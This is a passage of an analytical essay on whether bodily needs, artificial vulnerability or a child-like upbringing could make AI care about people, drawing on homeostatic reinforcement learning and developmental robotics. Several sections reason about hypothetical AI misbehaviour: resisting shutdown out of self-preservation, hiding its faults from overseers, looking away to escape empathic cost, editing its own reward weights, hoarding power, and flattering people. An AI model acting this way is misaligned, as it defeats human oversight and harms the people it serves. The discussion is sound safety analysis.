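Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who replied to Rao, takes a middle position on how much bodies matter to intelligence. He cites the Irish writer Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who was almost completely paralysed from birth and typed with a stick attached to his forehead, but became an acclaimed poet and author. Byrnes thinks that whatever turns out to be necessary, such as hormone-like signals or a virtual body, could be added to an AI running on a chip.

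These cases show that someone can lack sight or nearly all voluntary movement and still understand the human world extremely well. But Kelli had hands, and she knew what it was like to be hungry or bump her head. Nolan couldn't control his limbs, but he could feel them. Both had the sensations that the argument about harm depends on, which an LLM lacks. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* similarly argues that LLMs are good evidence that much of meaning comes from how people use words, but that they don't refute the idea that children learn words partly through their bodies.

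People who have never felt pain because of a rare genetic condition are a closer comparison. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve of them. The twelve recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else, but they tended to underestimate how much an injury hurt when they heard about it or watched it happen without seeing or hearing the victim react. A robot that made the same mistake would be most dangerous to people who can't show that they are in pain, such as someone unconscious or under a collapsed shelf.

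An AI could probably correct much of this by learning how people rate different injuries, and text contains plenty of this information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about kitchen hazards in the SafetyALFRED tests suggest that models already know a lot of it. But people who can't feel pain still feel touch, hunger and fear. Nobody has ever lived without any bodily feeling and then reported what they understood, so no human case can settle the question completely.

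Having a body doesn't guarantee an understanding of harm either. Into the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that babies barely felt pain. These surgeons had felt pain themselves. Research on babies' stress responses, along with protests from parents, changed the practice, and an AI without a body could have read that research too.

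### Knowing what hurts and caring about it

If an AI learned everything a good nurse knows about what hurts, how badly and for how long, it would cause fewer accidents. For example, it would be less likely to overtighten a strap or lift a patient by the wrong arm.

An AI with a detailed map of the body's needs would also be better at hurting people if it had a reason to, because, as Miller points out, it could use the map to find weak points. He recalls a scene in *Terminator 2* in which a robot stitching a woman's wounds agrees with her that its files on human anatomy must make it a more efficient killer.

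The same gap can appear in a system that isn't hostile. In Alt's tests, DeepSeek's model poured bleach into acid even though it had noted the danger. A more vivid account of what chlorine gas does to the lungs might not have helped, because the model already had the fact it needed and didn't act on it.

Feeling pain clearly gives people a motive to avoid injuring themselves, but whether it keeps them from injuring others depends on whether they care about other people's pain. Someone who has burned a hand pulls it back from the stove without consulting any rule, so a person who thinks AI needs a body could argue that feeling may supply a motive that reading leaves out. But a skilled torturer has also felt pain, can recognize it in a face, and knows what hurts at least as well as a nurse does. He uses that experience and knowledge to make his victim's pain worse.

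## Whether bodily needs would make an AI care about people

Some neuroscientists want to build machines that would be hurt by a person's pain. They think a machine must first be vulnerable to harm, because it could then treat harm to a person as though it were harm to itself. Feeling pain and recognising it in others is not enough, since a torturer does both and his victim's pain doesn't hurt him.

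### Machines with something to lose

People usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio ask whose goals those are. A chess program aims to win because its programmers wanted it to, and it is no worse off when it loses. Man and Damasio propose giving a machine a "meta-goal" of preserving itself, as animals do through homeostasis. They hope such a machine could come to care about what it does.

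Man and Damasio's designs draw on soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials. A soft skin full of sensors can register a cut or a squeeze anywhere on its surface, so the machine has much more to protect than its battery level. According to the entertainment site Nerdist, Man and Damasio say they start by "introducing vulnerability", whereas an engineer who wanted a resilient robot would normally add armour.

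In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to AI safety. Man and Damasio are co-authors, as is Marco Iacoboni, who later worked on the proposal for internal embodiment. They argue that most research on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings and respond suitably, but not to be affected by them. In their view, this produces something like a sociopath, who can read people well without being troubled by their pain. They conclude that AI also needs artificial vulnerability.

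Some early research at the University of Southern California fits their suspicion that instructions to be kind aren't enough. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable reports that doctoral student Roshni Lulla found it easy to prompt chatbots into callous personas, while prompts for strong kindness left them "just kind of neutral". But developers had presumably already trained these models to be considerate, so a prompt may not have been able to make them much kinder.

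The argument that vulnerability would make a machine kind has four steps:

1. The machine has needs, so some states are bad for it.
2. It represents harm to itself and acts to avoid it.
3. It maps harm to others onto its own state, so their distress is bad for it too.
4. It therefore avoids harming them.

Even a robot vacuum cleaner has a need and acts on it, but nobody expects it to feel empathy. The mapping in step 3 is harder to achieve. Robohub's *your robot doggie could really be pleased to see you* suggests that a robot able to predict how an action will affect itself already has the machinery to predict how it will affect others. That is plausible, but a robot could predict someone's pain accurately and still not care about it.

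### A network that depends on its own judgement

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) gave a need to a small neural network that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The need was for a suitable learning rate, the setting that determines how much a network changes after each example. A rate that is too low makes the network adapt slowly, and one that is too high makes learning unstable.

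The digits 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate, and the digits 5 to 9 raised it. Every 100 images, the network predicted how the current digit would change the rate, tested on recent examples whether that change would improve its accuracy, and then accepted or rejected the digit. Man and colleagues compare this to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and also drinks them to stay alert.

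The researchers repeatedly swapped the labels, so that every zero might count as a nine. A network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one when there were no swaps. When labels were swapped every 100 images, the fixed network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. The self-regulating network raised its learning rate when swaps became frequent but was slow to lower it again when they stopped.

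The experiment shows that a program can usefully regulate itself, but less was at stake for the program than Man and colleagues suggest. In their pseudocode, the learning rate changes according to the digit the network thinks it sees. A misread digit might make the network miss a chance to improve, but could not poison it as the wrong drink could poison a person. Man and colleagues did not compare their method with standard methods that adjust learning automatically. Because the experiment involved no one besides the network, it provides no evidence about whether needs lead to care.

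### Reward as relief

Designers of learning machines usually decide what earns a reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) instead derive the reward from the learner's needs. They developed the theory for animals, and others have since used it to simulate eating habits, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

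Each need is a variable with a set point, the level at which the need is fully met. In the simplest version, the drive D is the total distance of all these variables from their set points, and the reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows it:

D = |set point 1 − level 1| + |set point 2 − level 2| + …

reward = D before − D after

A robot with a set point of 100 units of charge and a current level of 60 has a drive of 40. If it charges to 90, its drive falls to 10 and its reward is 30. If it instead uses 5 units, its drive rises to 45 and its reward is −5.

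Keramati and Gutkin also make later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Without this discount, a robot that nearly ran flat at noon but recharged by evening would earn the same total as one that stayed charged all day. They prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the variables closest to their set points over time.

Nothing in this definition refers to anyone else. To include a person, the designers have to add the person's drive, multiplied by a weight w:

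D = D of the robot + w × D of the person

If w is 0, the person's need counts for nothing, and if w is 1, it counts as much as the robot's own.

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. A robot is 40 units short of charge when it sees that someone has fallen. Recharging would gain it 30 units. Helping would cost it 5 units and relieve 50 units of the person's need. If it can do only one of these now, it helps when:

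−5 + 50w > 30

w > 0.7

The robot's needs determine the 30 and the −5, but not the weight w. If its makers added temperature sensors and a skin that registers every scratch, w would still be whatever they had chosen. The robot's needs make it less likely to help here. If it had none, it would lose nothing by helping and gain nothing by charging, so any w above zero would be enough for it to help.

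A robot with a weight between 0.1 and 0.7 would recharge first and then come back to help, assuming the person was still there and it had nothing else to gain. That delay might be acceptable if the person had a twisted ankle, but not if they were bleeding heavily.

This simple version treats every unit of need alike, but food is worth more to a starving animal than to one that has just eaten. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by raising each distance to a power and taking a root of the total. For a single need, the power and root can be chosen so that the drive equals the square of the distance. If both the robot's and the person's drives work this way, and the person starts 50 units short, the weight the robot needs before it will help depends strongly on its charge.

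| Robot's shortage of charge | Weight needed, simple distance | Weight needed, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units (it can gain only 20) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 40 units | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| 80 units | 0.7 | 1.89 |

In the last row, a robot that counted the person's need as equal to its own would still leave the person on the floor. Its makers could reduce the problem by keeping it well charged, but a long power cut would leave robots short of charge just when more people needed help.

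Using changes in a person's need as the reward does give a robot less reason to cause harm that it can then fix. A robot that received ten points for every person it picked up could gain points by tripping people first. If its reward came from changes in the person's need, it would lose as much by tripping someone as it gained by helping them up, as long as it registered both changes.

### Simulated agents that share food

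In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested this kind of weight directly. Their simplest simulation is modeled on experiments in which one capuchin monkey had food and could share it with another through a mesh. At each step, an agent with food either eats it or passes it to a partner that cannot act. Each agent is either well fed or hungry, and a run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps.

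The agent with food learned by trial and error under four conditions.

| Condition | Agent sees partner's state | Partner's drive counts, with w = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, even when the partner wasn't hungry |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the partner was hungry |

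An agent that could see its partner's hunger, but whose reward didn't depend on it, let the partner starve. This supports the claim by Christov-Moore and colleagues that recognising feelings isn't enough. The reward also implies this result, because passing food didn't benefit the agent. Yoshida and Man show mathematically that eating is always the best choice for an agent that pursues only its own homeostasis.

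Helping also required little sacrifice in this simulation. Being hungry adds about 2.9 to an agent's drive. A well-fed agent that gives its food away has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, an expected loss of about 0.29, and gains 2.9w if its partner was hungry. An agent looking one step ahead would therefore share with a hungry partner at any weight w above 0.1. The simulation doesn't show whether an agent with a weight of 0.5 would still help when it had more to lose, as in the example with the fallen person.

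In another simulation, both agents roamed a field, and either could run so low on energy that it couldn't move until its partner fed it. Each therefore had a possible selfish reason to keep the other alive. But agents that gave no weight to the partner's drive didn't learn to help. This is evidence against the idea that shared vulnerability alone would produce kindness, although longer training might have changed the result.

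*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier version of the work, similarly concludes that helping seems to require some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

### What would make the mirroring last

Proponents of vulnerable machines don't claim that bodily needs alone would make an AI care about people. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself", and proponents expect this mirroring to supply w. But somebody has to build the mirroring and decide how strong it should be. Yoshida and Man chose the 0.5 themselves, and their agents couldn't change it. In people, evolution did much of this, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes innate human drives as a possible starting point for alignment.

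Crable describes a version, patented by Damasio in the US, that doesn't need mirroring. The AI would monitor variables that represent its "integrity" or "health". Bad actions would disturb these variables, and good actions would restore them. But someone would still have to specify which actions are bad, and treating the penalty as damage to the AI's health doesn't make that any easier than it is with an ordinary reward function.

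A robot with mirroring could also escape the mirrored need by looking away. In the example, helping earns the robot −5 + 50w. If it turns its camera to the wall and its estimate of the person's need drops to zero, it earns the same 50w, plus 30 for staying on the charger. Looking away then earns 35 more than helping, whatever the weight w.

People do something similar. In a 1981 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, students watched a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, and they could offer to take her place. Of the students told that she was unlike them, 64% offered when they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% did when they could leave.

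Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't look away from their partner, because the simulation always showed them the partner's state or outward expression. A real robot could look away, but designers could make its estimate of a person's need persist until it had good evidence that the person was all right. They would then have to stop the robot from producing false evidence. Sedating someone with a broken arm can relax their face as effectively as treating the arm, so the robot would need information besides the person's expression.

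An AI that could edit its own program might also be able to lower w. It would refuse to do so if it judged the change by its present concerns, because more people would be left without help, but it might well accept if it only wanted the highest future reward, because it would no longer lose reward when people suffered. Mirroring is therefore most likely to last in a system that cares about the people themselves and treats its internal signal only as information about them. Proponents would have to show that training produces such a system, and the simulations so far are much too simple to test this.

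A robot's owner may be a more immediate problem. If a warehouse robot stopped to check on people whenever they sighed, the manager would probably want to lower the weight given to mirroring. Makers could lock that setting, but they would also have to retest the robot after each software update, because further training for speed could unintentionally weaken the mirroring.

### A reason to resist being switched off

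Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to keep itself running. Man and Damasio cite his paper, but they would make self-preservation a goal in itself, which could make a robot harder to control. Clear instructions ended the resistance to shutdown in Google DeepMind's tests, but a machine that needed to survive would have a reason to resist even when it had no task to finish.

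Man and colleagues acknowledge that robots optimized for self-preservation could be dangerous, and suggest giving them more feelings so they can empathise with others' interest in survival. That might stop a robot from hurting a technician sent to switch it off. But empathy can also give a robot a reason to resist being switched off. If a care robot expects its patient to suffer while it is off, a higher w strengthens its motive to stay on.

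A better reply is that designers can choose how to score shutdown. Under Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward, a fully charged robot has no more reward to gain, because its drive can only rise and then fall back. If shutdown is scored as no change in drive, this robot loses no reward when it is turned off. A robot that is 40 units short of full charge would lose the reward it expected from recharging, so it would have a reason to resist shutdown until it was charged. Designers could also treat shutdown as a safe state like sleep, since a robot that is off uses very little energy. This would make the robot easier to control, but it would abandon much of what Man and Damasio mean by self-preservation.

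Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown when it breaks moral rules could simply teach it to avoid detection. This is a good argument against relying on threats, and it also applies to a machine that fears shutdown because its designers gave it a need to survive. Such a machine would have a reason to hide its faults from anyone who might switch it off.

Needs can also bring robots into competition with people, for instance over electricity in a power cut. Homeostatic needs have an advantage here because they can be satisfied. A robot needs no more charge once its battery is full, whereas a program that tries to make as much money as possible has no such limit.

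However, a robot that anticipates a shortage may start hoarding. Keramati and Gutkin's theory accounts for this kind of anticipation in animals. In an experiment they discuss, animals received the same signal before every injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days they learned to counteract the drop, and when the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Similarly, a robot that had learned to associate storm warnings with power cuts might collect spare batteries long before it needed them. Its needs alone wouldn't limit how much it collected, but designers could restrict what it can take.

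### Cruelty and favouritism

Crable points out that human sociopaths fear consequences for themselves. They are vulnerable and harm people anyway, which is a problem for the idea that vulnerability is what AI lacks. Proponents can answer that sociopaths lack the connection between their own distress and other people's, which Christov-Moore and colleagues want to add to AI. This answer is consistent, but it means that kindness comes from the connection and that bodily needs matter much less.

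Ordinary people feel for others but can still want revenge or enjoy a rival's humiliation. In the formula, w is then negative, so another's distress becomes rewarding. A programming error could also make w negative in a machine. In 2019, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a language model overnight, and it learned to write the kind of text that people rated worst. A simple test before release would probably catch a reversed sign, but it might miss a weight that became negative only towards people who had insulted the robot.

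Empathy can also be unfair without being cruel. In Batson's experiment, among students who could leave, 91% of those who believed the woman was like them offered to take her place, compared with 18% of those who thought she was unlike them. A robot might similarly favour people it can see. Suppose everyone has a need of 50 units, and the robot gives a weight of 0.8 to one person in the room and 0.05 to each of ten people elsewhere. It would then value meeting the one person's need at 40 and meeting all ten of the others' needs at 25.

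Similarity causes a further problem in Yoshida and Man's last set of experiments, where agents had to work out a partner's energy from its outward expression. All agents expressed their energy in the same way, so an agent could learn to read its own expression and apply this to its partner. In one experiment, the agent had to carry food across a grid to a trapped partner. Without a weight on the partner's drive, runs lasted about 300 to 370 steps. With the weight, both survived for an average of 2,147 steps if the agent used its reading only as a motive, and up to 2,812 if it could also use information about the partner's state to choose its actions.

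Robots and people have different physiologies, so the signs that a robot has an overheated motor or a low battery differ from the signs that a person is in pain, such as a grimace. A robot that learned to interpret others' states from its own would understand robots of the same model best. It might help another robot avoid shutdown but fail to notice that the patient beside it was in pain.

Designers could reduce this risk by training the robot on human faces, voices and medical records, and by giving people more weight than machines. They could also use fixed rules where empathy is unreliable, as hospitals do when they treat patients by urgency rather than by how much the staff like them. But if the robot learned about human pain and hunger from human data, it would not need its own pain or hunger to recognise them in people.

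An agent may not need to be good at recognizing others' needs to care about them. When Yoshida and Man left the part that reads expressions untrained, agents with a weight on their partner's drive still kept themselves and their partners alive for an average of 1,628 steps in the grid, although the results varied widely. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and call for further experiments. A robot that means well but misjudges what people need could still endanger them, for example if it kept feeding someone who was about to have surgery.

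### Needs without a body

None of these experiments used a robot. Man and colleagues' network had a learning rate to regulate, and Yoshida and Man's agents had a number that stood for energy. The version of internal embodiment that Kadambi and colleagues described in *Neuron* wouldn't require a body either. If needs can make an AI care about people, that is a reason to give it needs, which even a chatbot could have without a body.

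The best reply is that simulated needs are arbitrary. A programmer can reset a simulated battery by typing a number, but a real battery runs down whatever value the software shows. Man and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier systems, whose designers labelled some values "homeostatic" even though the machine's ability to function didn't depend on them.

But their network meets this requirement without a body, because its learning rate affects how well it learns. Physical damage may be harder to undo, which could give a robot a more stable reason to protect itself, though not to protect anyone else. Someone could still change the robot's w by typing a number.

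### Whether it would be wrong to build one

If a machine's distress were real, building the machine could wrong it. In *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, Novelli proposes using an AI's behaviour to judge whether it feels anything. This would be especially hard with a homeostatic robot, because its makers would have designed it to act as though harm mattered to it, whether or not it felt anything.

Mirroring could multiply the suffering. A hospice robot that gave high weight to its patients' needs would spend its working life close to distress it couldn't relieve. If it felt any of this, a company that sold 10,000 copies would have created 10,000 such lives. And if it also had an interest in staying alive, people would need to be able to switch it off for their own safety but would have a moral reason not to.

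In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Man and Damasio want to use their machines partly to investigate consciousness and feeling, so the moratorium would probably rule out some of their work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, worries instead that people will mistake AI for sentient beings, and in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* (2026) he calls for design norms and laws to prevent this.

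One defence of these machines is that people have children knowing the children will suffer. But parents usually expect their children's lives to be worth living and take on long-term duties towards them. Someone who buys a cleaning robot hasn't agreed to anything similar.

Another defence is that the machines might not need to feel anything. According to Nerdist, Man and Damasio suggest that robots could benefit from "acting as if they have feeling", even if they never have inner experience in the human sense. Yoshida and Man's agents support this, since they feed each other even though few people would think such tiny programs suffer.

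Designers could also make the numbers smaller. If every need in the example were a thousandth as large, the robot would still help whenever w was above 0.7, because only the proportions matter. Smaller numbers might mean milder suffering, but nobody knows whether the size of a reward is related to how intensely a machine would feel.

A more cautious design would leave out the robot's own needs and keep the weight on people's needs. A simple rule could send the robot to its charger when the battery was low, as robot vacuums do, without the battery otherwise affecting its goals. The robot would then have no reason to avoid shutdown for its own sake, though it could still have reason to avoid it for a patient's sake. Designers would still have to choose w and prevent the robot from looking away.

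## Whether an AI could be raised like a child

Parents don't choose how much weight their children will give to other people's needs. If an AI could learn to care about people through its upbringing, its designers wouldn't have to set that weight by hand.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) was looking for a shortcut to intelligence, not to kindness. He guessed that a program able to pass for a human in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand a day, so sixty people working at his pace could finish in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away:

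60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 billion

Alan Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped this would be much easier because he pictured a child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

Turing didn't think the machine needed legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment less likely. But these signals carry very little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, and was hit for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it, so the teacher would also need a language. Turing taught a simple machine a few things this way but didn't consider the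 experiment a real success.

Turing expected to build one child machine after another and keep the changes that helped, and he compared the machine's design to heredity. So he knew that the starting design mattered, though he may have been wrong about how simple it could be.

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) turned the idea into a safety proposal in *Safe Baby AGI*. They say that hand-coding even a child's knowledge is nearly impossible, so an AGI would have to start out like a baby. They argue that it would be fairly harmless at that stage, and that a proper education is the best hope of keeping it safe later.

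A toddler in a rage does little damage because it is weak, ignorant and bad at planning. By the time a child is old enough to drive a car, other people have seen years of its behaviour. An AI's abilities needn't develop together as a child's do. An LLM takes in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime before its developers start training it to behave well. A clever AI could also behave well until people trusted it, and then stop. Still, giving an AI a small, weak body and adding strength as it earns trust seems sensible, even if the upbringing teaches it no values.

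### Robots that learn as infants do

In 1993, Rodney Brooks's group at MIT began building Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and two arms but no legs. Daniel Dennett, who took part in the project, wrote in 1994 that Cog would go through an artificial infancy, and that its engineers would have to arrange for it to enjoy learning and dislike error. Cog learned to reach for objects it saw and to find their edges by poking them. It never got beyond the skills of a young infant, and MIT retired it in 2003.

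Cynthia Breazeal, a member of the same group, built Kismet, a robotic head with big eyes and movable ears. Kismet could tell praise from scolding by the melody of a person's voice and change its expression to match. Visitors often spoke to it as people speak to babies. But Kismet brightened at praise because Breazeal and her colleagues had built in that response, not because visitors had taught it.

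In 2004, a European consortium led from Genoa began work on the iCub, a robot about a metre tall and modelled on a small child. The consortium published the designs, and dozens of laboratories now have one. In a 2015 experiment by Anthony Morse, Linda Smith and colleagues, an iCub heard a new word while an object it had seen earlier was out of sight. The robot learned to connect the word with the object because it was in the same posture as when it had looked at the object. Infants did the same. This is good evidence that a body can help with learning names, but learning values is a very different task.

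Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, conclude that AI systems that learn this way have not surpassed children younger than toddlers. Supporters still think the approach is worth pursuing. Doya (2019), in *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, recommends studying how an agent acquires intelligence by interacting with its environment, because an AI that does well on many tasks may be just a collection of specialized systems. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* proposes developing helpful behaviour in stages. In its simulation, what an agent learned from one kind of helping carried over to another.

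None of the robots in these projects reached the age at which children begin to share toys or tell lies, so the projects didn't test whether an upbringing can teach values.

### Bringing up AI among people

In 2009, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, and Stephan Bugaj proposed an "AGI preschool", where robots or simulated characters would learn from human teachers in a room with blocks and drawing materials. In 2012, Goertzel and Joel Pitt recommended giving a young AGI plenty of ethical instruction suited to its stage of development, and keeping people closely involved when it began to improve itself. Goertzel later worked with David Hanson, the roboticist who created the android Sophia. Hanson thinks machines should learn compassion through relationships with people, and he gives his robots expressive faces partly so that people will want to form those relationships.

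The results so far are modest. Goertzel's company made virtual dogs that learned tricks from demonstrations and rewards. Sophia became famous, but in 2017 Goertzel acknowledged that it didn't have human-like general intelligence. In a small pilot study, Goertzel, Hanson and others had Sophia lead people through meditation and conversation, and the participants reported feeling more loving afterwards. The study measured the effect on the people, but supporting the proposal would require evidence of an effect on the robot. Sophia has met thousands of people, but its partly scripted software couldn't become kinder by meeting them.

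In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a more careful reason to learn from child-rearing. She points out that people have always had to raise intelligent, independent beings who share their values but can also revise them. Most theories of cooperation describe bargains between independent adults, but a father with a newborn extends his own interests to include the baby's instead of trading one against the other. Caregivers also pass on what earlier generations valued while giving children a protected place to experiment. Gopnik thinks caregiving could be a better model for alignment than a fixed goal, because people often don't know what they want and circumstances change.

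Gopnik's column describes the teacher's role well, but anyone who takes on that role has to accept that the pupil may reject the teacher's values. Parents can live with that because a rebellious teenager can't take over a power grid. Gopnik herself says that children's goals have served the whole community only "by and large" and "at least, so far". She also assumes that the pupil will respond to care as a baby does.

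### The detached lever

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, compared the idea of raising an AI to a mistake in an old science-fiction show. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass straight through asteroids. They find the lever that switches this ability on, pry it off and fit it to their own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky called this the detached lever fallacy, and he thinks that parental love is such a lever. The argument goes roughly like this:

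1. Children respond to love and discipline as they do because of machinery they are born with.
2. An AI has similar machinery only if somebody builds it or its training happens to produce it.
3. Treating the AI lovingly doesn't install the machinery.
4. So a loving upbringing won't make an AI care about people unless something else has supplied the machinery first.

A lot of evidence supports the first step. Yudkowsky notes that children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a new language with a full grammar, supplying structure that the adults didn't provide. *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds the example of the Soviet Union's failed attempt to produce a selfless "New Soviet Man". That example is weaker because it shows that human nature resists re-education,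 and an AI might resist less. But an AI that was easier to shape would still need something that made kind treatment result in kindness rather than something else.

Steven Byrnes points to wolves and chimpanzees that people have raised from birth with love and firm boundaries. Such stories often end in terrible injuries. In 2009, a chimpanzee named Travis, who had lived in a Connecticut home since he was a baby, mauled his owner's friend, destroying her face and hands.

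More controlled comparisons suggest the same thing. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a baby chimpanzee, Gua, and for nine months treated her as far as possible like their infant son, Donald. Gua was quicker than Donald to obey instructions and eat with a spoon, but she never learned to speak, and Donald began to copy her food calls. In the early 2000s, researchers in Budapest raised wolf and dog puppies by hand, treating both much the same. When the animals later faced a food puzzle they couldn't solve, the dogs soon looked round at their human companion, while the wolves mostly kept trying on their own.

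These cases show that the same home can have very different effects on different species. They don't suggest that an AI would turn violent, because it would have neither a child's instincts nor a chimpanzee's. Byrnes's example of a chess program is a closer comparison. Suppose a robot wanders round a family's house until it finds a chessboard, then spends ten years playing against itself. The parents could hug it every night, but it would learn only chess, because its reward function depends only on winning.

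Yudkowsky also claimed that a conditional response always needs more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs a way to sense cold as well as a way to grow fur. He concluded that it would be easier to program an AI to be nice in all circumstances than to become nice if its parents were. A reader objected that general abilities are an exception, since a program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply all but a few pairs. This is a fair point about skills, because a good general learner in a kind household would learn a great deal about kindness without special machinery, including how to predict it and perhaps how to exploit it, but the learner wouldn't necessarily want to be kind in return.

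The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether he would at least agree that a grown AI depends on the environment that raised it. He agreed, but added that the programmers decide how it depends on that environment. LLMs complicate that last point a little, because they may pick up human-like responses to kindness from the text they learn to imitate, without anyone deciding that they should.

Upbringing still matters for a learner that has the innate social instincts. Children from Romania's orphanages, where they had food but almost no affection, had unusually high rates of lasting social difficulties even after good families adopted them. Byrnes sums up the requirements as innate social instincts plus the right life experience, though "times" might be more accurate than "plus", because if either one is close to zero, so is the result.

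### Instincts first, then a family

A stronger version of the proposal takes all this into account. In 2017, David Jilk and three co-authors argued that an AGI imitating the essential computations of the human brain might need basic drives towards social contact to develop its mental abilities, and that these drives might also make it friendlier to people. Engineers would first work out how human social instincts operate, then build them into the AI, and only then raise it in a loving family. Jilk's later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, again recommends a caring upbringing much like a human child's. He thinks no formula could capture everything that matters to people, so an AI trained to maximise one would probably be misaligned.

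Byrnes's view of the brain shows how the first stage might work. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AGI, says that more than 90% of the brain learns from scratch and a much smaller part steers it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that the steering part is mostly fixed from birth and supplies the goals and rewards that determine what the rest learns. If this is right, Turing was correct that the notebook is mostly blank, but he was too optimistic in hoping that the remaining mechanism would be easy to program. Nobody has yet described that mechanism in enough detail to copy it.

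*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a newer post by Byrnes, focuses on two rewards. "Sympathy reward" makes it feel good when a friend feels good, and "approval reward" makes it feel good when someone feels good while thinking about you. Byrnes would leave out the drives to pick fights and to enjoy an enemy's suffering. Even the nicer drives could go wrong in a very powerful AI. Sympathy reward alone might lead it to put everyone on a heroin drip. Approval reward could counteract this by making the AI proud of respecting people's choices, but it could also lead the AI to flatter people or to alter their brains so that they admired it more.

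*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises another worry, that a partial imitation of a brain might lack safeguards that an exact copy would have. One of Jilk's co-authors has since abandoned the approach as inadequate, because human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer and because people who have them still take part in slavery and genocide when their society encourages it. The second reason is more worrying, because better neuroscience wouldn't remove it.

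### Whether the AI would still need parents

Byrnes, who last revised his assessment in January 2026, thinks that raising an AI in a loving family would probably work once it had the right instincts. But people couldn't rely on what they know of humans to predict the AI's character, because its copied instincts will be incomplete, it may be far more intelligent than anyone alive, and it probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community. Its makers would therefore need to know how instincts and experience combine to produce morality, which nobody understands yet.

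Byrnes also doubts that childhood would have a lasting effect, because he expects brain-like AGI to keep learning throughout its life. Parents often shape a child who lives with them, but years after moving away, the grown child may settle into quite different habits and beliefs that suit them better. An AI could likewise drift towards whatever its reward function and the outside world favoured. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training, as they do in most of today's robots, wouldn't drift in this way, but it also couldn't learn much from its later life.

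He accepts that it could matter a great deal whether an AI spends its childhood with decent people. A young AI might take irreversible actions before it had time to outgrow its early wishes, or it might edit its own program to make those wishes permanent.

His practical objection is about time. Computer chips switch roughly ten million times as fast as neurons. Even if engineers were ten thousand times worse than nature at running a brain's operations in parallel, a simulated brain could still run a thousand times as fast as a real one:

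10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000

20 years ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1 week

Byrnes stresses that the real speed-up could be much lower or higher. But if it were about a thousandfold, the AI could get 20 years of experience in a week, apart from any that involved living people. If its upbringing included 5,000 hours of conversation with them, that part would take about 30 weeks, even with someone on duty day and night. Developers would probably need several attempts, so a company that skipped the parenting could finish long before one that didn't.

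Ten copies of the AI could talk to ten people at once and then pool what they learned, which would cut the 30 weeks to three. But it isn't clear how well their experiences could be merged. Another suggestion is to use an LLM as the parent, since it could keep up with a fast child. But the child might learn the LLM's faults, and the reason for involving a family was that people care about children in a way that engineers haven't reproduced.

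As a shortcut, Byrnes prefers letting the AI watch videos of people to having it live with them. He cites anthropological research suggesting that in most cultures adults do little deliberate teaching, and that children learn mainly by observing. The makers could play the videos at high speed, label which people in them deserve admiration, and decide whom the AI would admire. Parents have less control over which friends their teenager chooses.

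According to the newer post, video might be enough to teach sympathy, since a viewer can feel good when a character is happy. But it can't teach the wish for approval, because nobody on the recording is thinking about the viewer. To learn that, the AI would have to interact with living people who can be pleased or disappointed with it. Byrnes suggests that ordinary conversation might be enough, for example when someone asks for help with a problem and says "great!" on seeing the answer.

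### What an android body would add

At each stage of this plan, an android would contribute something, but often there is a cheaper substitute.

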